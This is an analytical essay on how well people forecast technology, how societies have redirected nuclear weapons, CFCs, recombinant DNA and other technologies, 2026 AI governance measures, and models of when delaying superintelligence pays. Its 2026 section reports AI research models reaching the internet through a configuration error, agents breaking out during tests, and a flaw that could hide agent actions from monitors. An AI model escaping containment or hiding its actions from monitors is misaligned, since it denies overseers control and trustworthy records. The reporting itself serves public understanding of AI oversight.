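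People have forecast some things accurately decades ahead. A 1980 forecast in Muehlhauser's collection put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3 per cent above the actual figure of about 6.15 billion. Population has momentum, since many of the women who would have children over the next twenty years were already alive and could be counted.

It also grows slowly, which keeps forecasting errors small. If a forecaster assumes growth of 1 per cent a year and the true rate is 0.8 per cent, her forecast will be 16 per cent too high after seventy-five years. Computing power grows much faster. If she assumes growth of 40 per cent a year and the true rate is 35 per cent, her forecast will be about 44 per cent too high after ten years and about fifteen times the true figure after seventy-five.

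Climate scientists have also forecast well. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and the number rose to 14 after correcting for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The modellers were therefore better at predicting how the atmosphere would respond to emissions than at predicting the emissions themselves.

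Forecasts of how inventions will affect people's lives have a much worse record. In the 1964 BBC broadcast where he imagined working from Tahiti, Clarke correctly expected that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth, but he concluded that cities would no longer make sense as places to meet. Fifty years later, more than half of humanity lived in cities, up from about a third when he spoke. Communication got cheaper, as he expected, but people still wanted to live near jobs, universities and one another.

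Arb's results support this. Across all three writers, 51 per cent of predictions about what technology could do came true, but only 35 per cent of those about its effects on the economy or culture did. Clarke made most of the predictions, and the two kinds of prediction may not have been equally difficult. But each writer did worse on the effects. The planner of 1951 would also have found these harder to predict.

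### Forecasts of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock works, ran a tournament in 2022 on risks to humanity this century. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has put the chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity at 70 per cent. His estimate covers more than extinction, but that can hardly explain why it is over a hundred times the median superforecaster's.

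Nobody can score those numbers yet, but the tournament also asked about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, and experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent.

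Some forecasters have greatly underestimated AI progress even one year ahead. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. The median forecast was that AI would solve 12.7 per cent of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3 per cent. These forecasters had a precise question, stated probabilities and had a reason to be accurate, so the usual weaknesses of old forecasts can't explain the miss.

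The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI surpasses the best human programmers early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. When members of the project checked the scenario's predictions for 2025, they judged that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. This error is much smaller than being a decade off about the Olympiad, but the project was also forecasting less far ahead.

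Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress too. In the same tournament, superforecasters and experts expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon dioxide captured from the air than there was in 2024. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy so far on short-term questions and how much long-run danger they saw. A government therefore has no good way to use track records to decide whom to trust about 2100, or to choose between 0.38 per cent and 70 per cent.

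Anyone who correctly predicted the Olympiad result would still have had to work out whether it would lead to better drugs, fewer jobs for mathematicians or faster AI research.

### What people can foresee

The accuracy of forecasts seems to depend less on how many years ahead people look than on what they are trying to predict. The table lists the results roughly from most to least predictable. The order is a judgement because the rows use different measures.

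| Kind of forecast | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow totals, such as population | 20 years | About 3% too high |
| A physical response to a known cause, such as warming from emissions | Up to about 50 years | 14 of 17 projections consistent, after correcting for emissions and other influences |
| An event with a few known requirements, such as a nuclear test | 25 years | Experts ranked 97% of pairs correctly |
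| Abilities that extend an existing trend, such as cheaper computing | 33 years | About 80% accurate |
| An event with many possible causes, such as a change of borders | 25 years | About 75% of pairs ranked correctly |
| Effects of inventions on the economy and culture | 30 years or more | About 35% accurate |

Inventions that nobody has yet imagined have no row, because nobody wrote down a forecast to score.

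Some parts of AI's future are among the easier things to predict. Training the largest models takes advanced chips, a lot of electricity and a small number of skilled people, so outsiders can estimate which countries and companies will be able to do it over the next few years, much as specialists could with nuclear weapons. This gets harder as costs fall and more groups can afford it. The general direction of AI's abilities is also fairly predictable because they have been improving along measurable trends, but people can badly misjudge the speed, as they did in the Olympiad and MATH forecasts.

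The questions people care about most belong near the bottom of the table. Whether people in 2101 will have satisfying work, govern themselves and raise families depends on how billions of people respond to AI, and on inventions AI may help make. AI could also make the forecasts at the top of the table less reliable. Demographers can forecast population because birth and death rates change slowly. If AI greatly lengthened human lives or wiped out humanity, their forecasts for 2101 would fail too.

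## Whether societies have redirected a technology on purpose

If people can rarely foresee what a technology will do to society, steering it depends on whether they can change its course without that foresight. Governments and scientists have tried to do this with nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, genetic engineering and biological weapons. Each time, they recognised a particular danger but had little idea what else the technology would do. With carbon emissions, by contrast, scientists foresaw the harm unusually well, but governments still did little about it for decades.

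### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them. On 21 March that year, he told reporters he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, then said the number might reach 25 during the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*).

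Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes an earlier warning by Kennedy that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only five had tested a weapon by then. He may have overestimated how many countries wanted nuclear weapons. But the version of his 1963 remarks in Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* includes the condition "unless we are successful". He was describing what might happen if nobody acted, so the 1963 forecast may have failed partly because people did act.

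In 1946, American officials proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve America's lead. The same work argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

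Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, the countries that already had them promised to share civilian technology and negotiate towards disarmament. Sweden gave up its weapons research, American pressure helped end programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Iraq ran a secret programme while a member, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors later gained wider powers to search.

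The number of nuclear states has stayed in single figures, even though many more countries could build a bomb now than in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. Its inspections make a secret bomb programme slower and riskier, but West Germany and Japan also relied on American protection, and many governments never wanted a bomb. The treaty did not stop the superpowers from building more warheads. The world had about 40,000 in 1968, when the treaty was signed, and about 70,000 in 1986. It has about 12,000 today.

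### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as refrigerants that wouldn't poison people or catch fire. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any damage to the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but world production later began to grow again.

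In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole that opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring, which no model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. The original agreement required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Scientific panels reviewed the evidence behind the Montreal Protocol at least every four years, and its members could then speed up existing cuts without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. A fund helped poorer countries switch to alternatives, members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and eventually every country joined.

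Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the planet. The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol had not planned for this, but the treaty could be amended, and in 2016 its members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons too.

Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). They assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3 per cent a year, reaching ten times its 1987 level by 2065. In their simulation, 17 per cent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The Protocol's real benefit is probably smaller, because people who saw the ozone layer disappearing would eventually have cut back even without a treaty. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so waiting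 until the damage was worse would have been very harmful.

### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked biologists everywhere to postpone the riskiest work, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

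About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Some experiments required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, others required sealed rooms, and a few had to wait. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in America, issued rules along these lines in 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants.

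Biologists then tested the risks they had feared. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, and within a few years most experiments were exempt. By 1982 patients could inject human insulin made by bacteria.

Asilomar is probably the best example of people slowing down, learning something and then going ahead. It is weaker evidence that people can avert a disaster, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The biologists also kept the problem narrow by leaving out weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and few of them had a commercial product to lose yet.

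### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme. Germs were unreliable on a battlefield, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them, while poorer countries might have used them as a cheap alternative. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, making and stockpiling these weapons but didn't provide for routine inspections.

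The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

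The Biological Weapons Convention achieved something, since the United States destroyed its stocks and no government now admits to having such weapons. But governments that kept their promise could not tell who was breaking it, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

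### Carbon emissions

The chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the Earth. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about this warming in 1965. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, which is close to modern estimates. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025.

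Societies have deliberately redirected energy technology a little. German subsidies and Chinese factories helped cut the price of solar panels by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, and the United Nations now projects just under 3 degrees of warming by 2100 under current policies, less than it expected a decade ago. But the people who negotiated limits on ozone-depleting chemicals acted sooner, though they knew less about the harm. The cost of preventing the harm seems to have mattered more than how well people could foresee it.

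### Where AI falls

The table compares the cases with advanced AI. The entries are judgements, and the one for recombinant DNA describes the field in 1975.

| | Producers | Visibility of harm | Substitutes | Checking compliance | Profit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A few governments | Obvious after Hiroshima | Protection by an ally | Fairly easy | Little |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A few large companies dominated | Hidden, then striking | Available within years | Fairly easy | Small |
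| Recombinant DNA | A small research community | None seen | Safer bacteria and laboratories | Possible through grants | Little |
| Biological weapons | A few governments | Usually secret | Other weapons | Very hard | Little |
| Carbon emissions | Nearly everyone | Slow and spread out | Expensive until recently | Fairly easy | Enormous |
| Advanced AI | A few leading companies, with many others behind | Clear for hacking, poor for gradual change | Partial | Hard | Enormous |

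AI most resembles CFCs in having so few leading producers that a regulator could meet all their chief executives at once. Makrehchi (2025) concludes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that treaties may be too slow for AI, because it has much lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology and models spread easily once released. This is a stronger objection to controlling existing models than to controlling future ones, which still take enormous numbers of chips to train.

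Compliance with an AI treaty would be harder to check than compliance with a nuclear weapons treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for AI because they combine legal promises with inspections. Inspectors can measure whether a plant has enriched uranium enough for a bomb or only for a power station, but no comparable measurement separates a dangerous AI model from a harmless one. Hatz lists other differences that critics raise: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop most of it, and experts disagree about its risks. She replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

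The lack of a substitute and the profits at stake are the largest obstacles to steering AI the way societies steered refrigeration away from CFCs. A person buying a refrigerator doesn't care which gas is inside, and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could sell the replacement. DuPont cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it when they looked likely, so rules can help create a substitute. But a business that wants the most capable AI system can't get the same thing from a weaker one, and in November investors were discussing a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

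AI is therefore harder to redirect than CFCs, though probably easier than carbon. The cases suggest that it will be easier to restrict a particular dangerous ability or training method, especially one companies can do without, than to limit how capable AI becomes.

### Why five cases give no success rate

Counting nuclear weapons, ozone and recombinant DNA as successes gives three out of five, but that is too few cases to show how often people succeed. Even if the five had been picked at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They are also famous cases, so they may not be representative. Suppose people had tried to redirect a hundred technologies and succeeded with ten. If historians wrote about every success and a tenth of the failures, a reader would find ten successes and nine failures, and might conclude that such efforts work about half the time.

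The bias can also run the other way, because scientists who abandon a dangerous idea early, as the biologists working towards mirror bacteria did, may leave little for a historian to notice. Nobody has a list of all the attempts, and people would disagree about how to score it, since having nine nuclear states is a success compared with having 25 but a failure compared with having none.

The cases show that societies can change a technology's course without foreseeing its full effects, which is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible.

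### AI in 2026

Companies and governments tried several ways of controlling AI in 2026. A binding measure is one that a regulator or court can enforce, while those who adopt a voluntary one can drop it. A measure redirects development if it changes what developers build or how they build it. If they release much the same product later, the measure has only delayed it.

| Measure | Binding? | Effect by early December 2026 |
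|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | No | Anthropic dropped it |
| OpenAI's training pauses | No | Short delays and tighter security |
| OpenAI's withheld model | No | A delay of about seven weeks |
| White House accord | No | Deadlines for audits and controls |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes | Requests for information |
| EU ban on AI for intimate images without consent | Yes | Developers must build in safeguards |
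| US-China dialogue | No | Talks and a promise about military AI |

### Company pledges and pauses

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore constrains Anthropic least when competitors are close, which is when a pause might matter most. Anthropic later delayed training a model, so it can still slow down, but it has no binding commitment to do so.

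In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security rules caused large costs and delays, and that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

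In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI let teams of AI agents try to escape, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access during training.

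In these pauses, as at Asilomar, developers stopped, improved containment and resumed work. The security measures also do more than delay training, because they change how OpenAI trains its models. But at Asilomar biologists debated the rules in front of journalists and a public agency later enforced them, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart. METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

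OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Bloomberg adds that the company wanted the model to be better at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

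The new model is no less dangerous, though it may well be more obedient. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, the trend that led Amodei to call for a slower pace. Withholding GPT-6.1 delayed a product by seven weeks but did not change OpenAI's direction.

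### The White House accord and European law

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee at each company review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The administration has also opened an investigation into several AI companies under existing consumer law, which does let it compel answers.

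The accord became more definite in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These dates will let outsiders see whether the companies keep their word. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and a company could pass an audit by following weak standards. Nothing in the accord limits what the companies may build.

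The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three per cent of turnover is about eleven days' revenue, which a company might gladly pay to stay ahead of its rivals. Losing the European market would hurt it much more. But the EU needs staff to use these powers, and its evaluation unit had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

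European officials sent AI companies their first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the officials are preparing to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer's break-ins, perhaps in December or January. The law exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing, but officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the law will leave a large gap, because some of the worst accidents happen during internal research.

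The clearest example of a binding rule that changes AI development is a narrow one. On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban also covers a general image tool if people can easily get it to produce such images and its provider hasn't built in adequate safeguards. Providers may have to remove material from the training data, train the model to refuse, or filter its output. Fines can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

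This rule has most of the advantages of the CFC rules. Victims can see the harm, and companies lose little profit by selling image tools without this ability. The EU has been slower where compliance costs more. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing until December 2027, and its rules for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

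### Washington and Beijing

Neither Europe nor the companies can settle the competition between America and China. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Before the agreement, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

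By November Trump's position had changed. After meeting Xi Jinping in China, he said that AI might be "too super" and that the two countries would set up joint guardrails. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, or when or how they would apply. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the trip that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Such a comparison could be useful even without a treaty, because each government would learn what worries the other.

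Small agreements have sometimes preceded larger ones. Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. But the superpowers already understood that a nuclear war would destroy them both. According to a study that Hatz discusses, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI competition stable. America tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, days before the summit. This may protect America's lead, but it could also remind Chinese officials of the objection to the Baruch Plan.

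The most specific promise so far concerns war. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would rule out the most extreme kind of automation if both sides kept to it. But an officer could comply by approving an AI-planned attack in five seconds, and neither government has explained how it would verify that the other had involved a human at all.

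## When hoping for a good outcome is a defensible bet

People will keep deciding how fast to develop AI without knowing how it will turn out, so going ahead and delaying are both bets. Going ahead can be the better bet, depending on how dangerous AI is, what people would lose by delaying, and what they could achieve during the delay.

### How much safety a delay has to buy

In an invented example, a good future is worth 100, a good future that arrives late because of delay is worth 98, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If going ahead carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, it is worth 90 on average. Delay is worth more only if it brings the risk below about 8.2 per cent, a cut of about 1.8 percentage points.

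| Risk of going ahead | Value of going ahead | Cut in risk needed for delay to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | About 2.0 points, more than the whole risk |
| 10% | 90 | About 1.8 points |
| 50% | 50 | About 1.0 point |

At a 1 per cent risk, going ahead is better than delaying. Even if delay removed all the danger, the future would be worth 98, compared with 99 for going ahead.

To be worthwhile, a delay must cut the risk by a similar number of percentage points whether the risk starts at 10 or 50 per cent. That cut is much harder to achieve at 10 per cent, because it means removing almost a fifth of the risk, compared with a fiftieth at 50 per cent. A delay that would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size, is worthwhile when the risk is above about 17 per cent.

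Delay may also raise the risk. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent and safety research during the delay would cut it by 3 points. Delay is then worth about 91, slightly more than going ahead. But if careless rivals used the time to catch up, and this added 4 points, the risk would rise to 11 per cent. Delay would then be worth only about 87, and it would be worse than going ahead even if it had no other drawback.

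A race is only one way a pause could backfire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists fourteen in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). For example, if companies stopped training new models while chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, giving people no chance to get used to the stages in between.

Being uncertain about the risk doesn't in itself favour going ahead or delaying, because the same uncertainty can support either choice. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Going ahead is worth 74.5 to her. If she believes delay would cut the higher figure to 45 per cent and leave the lower one alone, delay is worth about 75.5, so she should wait. If she believes it would cut the higher figure only to 48 per cent, delay is worth about 74, so she should go ahead.

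### What the disagreement is about

Two people who both put the chance of doom from AI at 10 per cent can still disagree about whether to delay it. One may think that two years of research would halve the risk, and the other that the research would not reduce it at all. They may also disagree about how much value a delay would lose. If it lost 10 per cent of the value of a good outcome instead of 2 per cent, it would have to remove the entire risk to break even.

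Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk so high that these other quantities hardly matter. At a 95 per cent risk, a delay that loses 2 needs to cut the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Amodei's case depends more on what researchers could learn in a year or two. Cowen expects large benefits and thinks rivals won't stop, so in his view delay loses a lot and may not make anyone safer.

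A person who would rather never build superintelligence has to compare building it with living in a world without it. If that world is worth 60 and a good future with superintelligence is worth 100, building it is the better bet as long as the risk is below 40 per cent. In general, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W/G, where W is the value of the world without the technology and G is the value of the world if the technology goes well. If W is 95 and G is still 100, the limit falls to 5 per cent. Jones and Bostrom both use this formula, but they value the two worlds very differently.

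### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2023, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year it has a 1 or 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the two risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

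He values a year of life at about $250,000, based on the figures used in American policy, which is about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year raises everybody's consumption by 10 per cent from then on. At a 1 per cent risk, people also lose, on average, 1 per cent of their future years. Since each year is worth six times their annual consumption, this is like losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. At a 2 per cent risk, the loss is 12 per cent, so people should switch the AI off at once.

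As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a little extra consumption. At a 1 per cent risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in it. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones writes the well-being from consumption c as u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, and a higher γ makes extra consumption lose value faster.

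When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, so people should run the AI for forty years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling improves life half as much as the one before, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

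In a second model, people face the whole risk at the moment they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept.

| | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, Jones's formula gives life today a value of 6 and can never give it more than 7, however rich people become. If the economy would otherwise stand still, a risk of up to one in seven would be worth accepting to get from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would provide half of that benefit anyway, so the limit is one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent, and an 8 per cent risk is too high even for unlimited wealth.

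The limit rises sharply if AI also halves the yearly death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Another healthy decade may be as good as the one before, whereas a fourth car adds little to a person's life. People would also be accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

Jones's numbers aren't enough to decide whether to build AI, and he doesn't claim they are. He finds a γ of 1 unappealing because it would justify almost any risk of extinction in return for unlimited consumption. But with a γ of 2, life could never become more than a sixth better than an average American's today, except by lasting longer. MacAskill, who thinks the best futures may be far better than people imagine, would probably reject that limit.

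The model also leaves out a third choice, spending money to make AI safer, which Jones examines in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He estimates that during the pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, or $5,000 a year for twenty years. Spending that much would make sense only if it removed the risk, and nobody knows how much it would reduce the risk.

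Small changes to such models can change which policy comes out best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that his code had mistakenly selected choices that were better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause was best in certain cases.

### Longer lives for people now alive

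Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He asks which choice would be best for people alive now, and deliberately leaves out everyone who might be born later.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and everyone keeps a healthy twenty-year-old's yearly risk of death, about 0.07 per cent. They would then live about 1,400 years on average. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

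Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of dying today for a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom acknowledges that most people wouldn't even toss a coin to double their remaining years or die at once, and some of his later models include this reluctance. The 97 per cent figure also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3 per cent a year, as in several of his later models, the highest acceptable risk of death falls to about 44 per cent. Without discounting, it is 33 per cent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life.

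Bostrom then asks how long to wait, assuming that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion each year. About one person in forty dies during each year of waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's research would save more people, on average, than would die. The table applies his formula, without discounting.

| Risk if launched now | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
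|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Fast research soon makes the launch fairly safe, and very slow research may not be worth waiting for. The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and research progresses at a steady, moderate pace.

He expects the fastest progress once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but haven't yet put it to use, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore advises them to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. This is sensible only if they can contain the system during testing, and containment can fail before any launch, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

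A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for acceleration, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. A respondent agreed that the interests of living people aren't all that matters, but defended studying one part of a complicated question at a time. That approach is reasonable, and Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. But the 97 per cent figure alone is very little help in deciding what governments should do.

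### Counting future generations

Bostrom had planned to study the question from a perspective that also counts people who may live in the future, but he explains in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set this aside to keep the paper from growing even longer.

Including future people changes what is lost by waiting. People who die of old age during a delay still lose their lives, but humanity continues, and later generations can still have the benefits. The main danger in waiting is that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months. By then the risk from AI would be just under 1 per cent.

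At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about half of the people now alive would die during those 29 years. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether to wait, because the delay would seem terrible to someone who cares only about people now alive and well worth it to someone who counts everyone who might ever live. The calculation assumes that research keeps cutting the risk by a tenth each year, but Bostrom expects progress to slow down.

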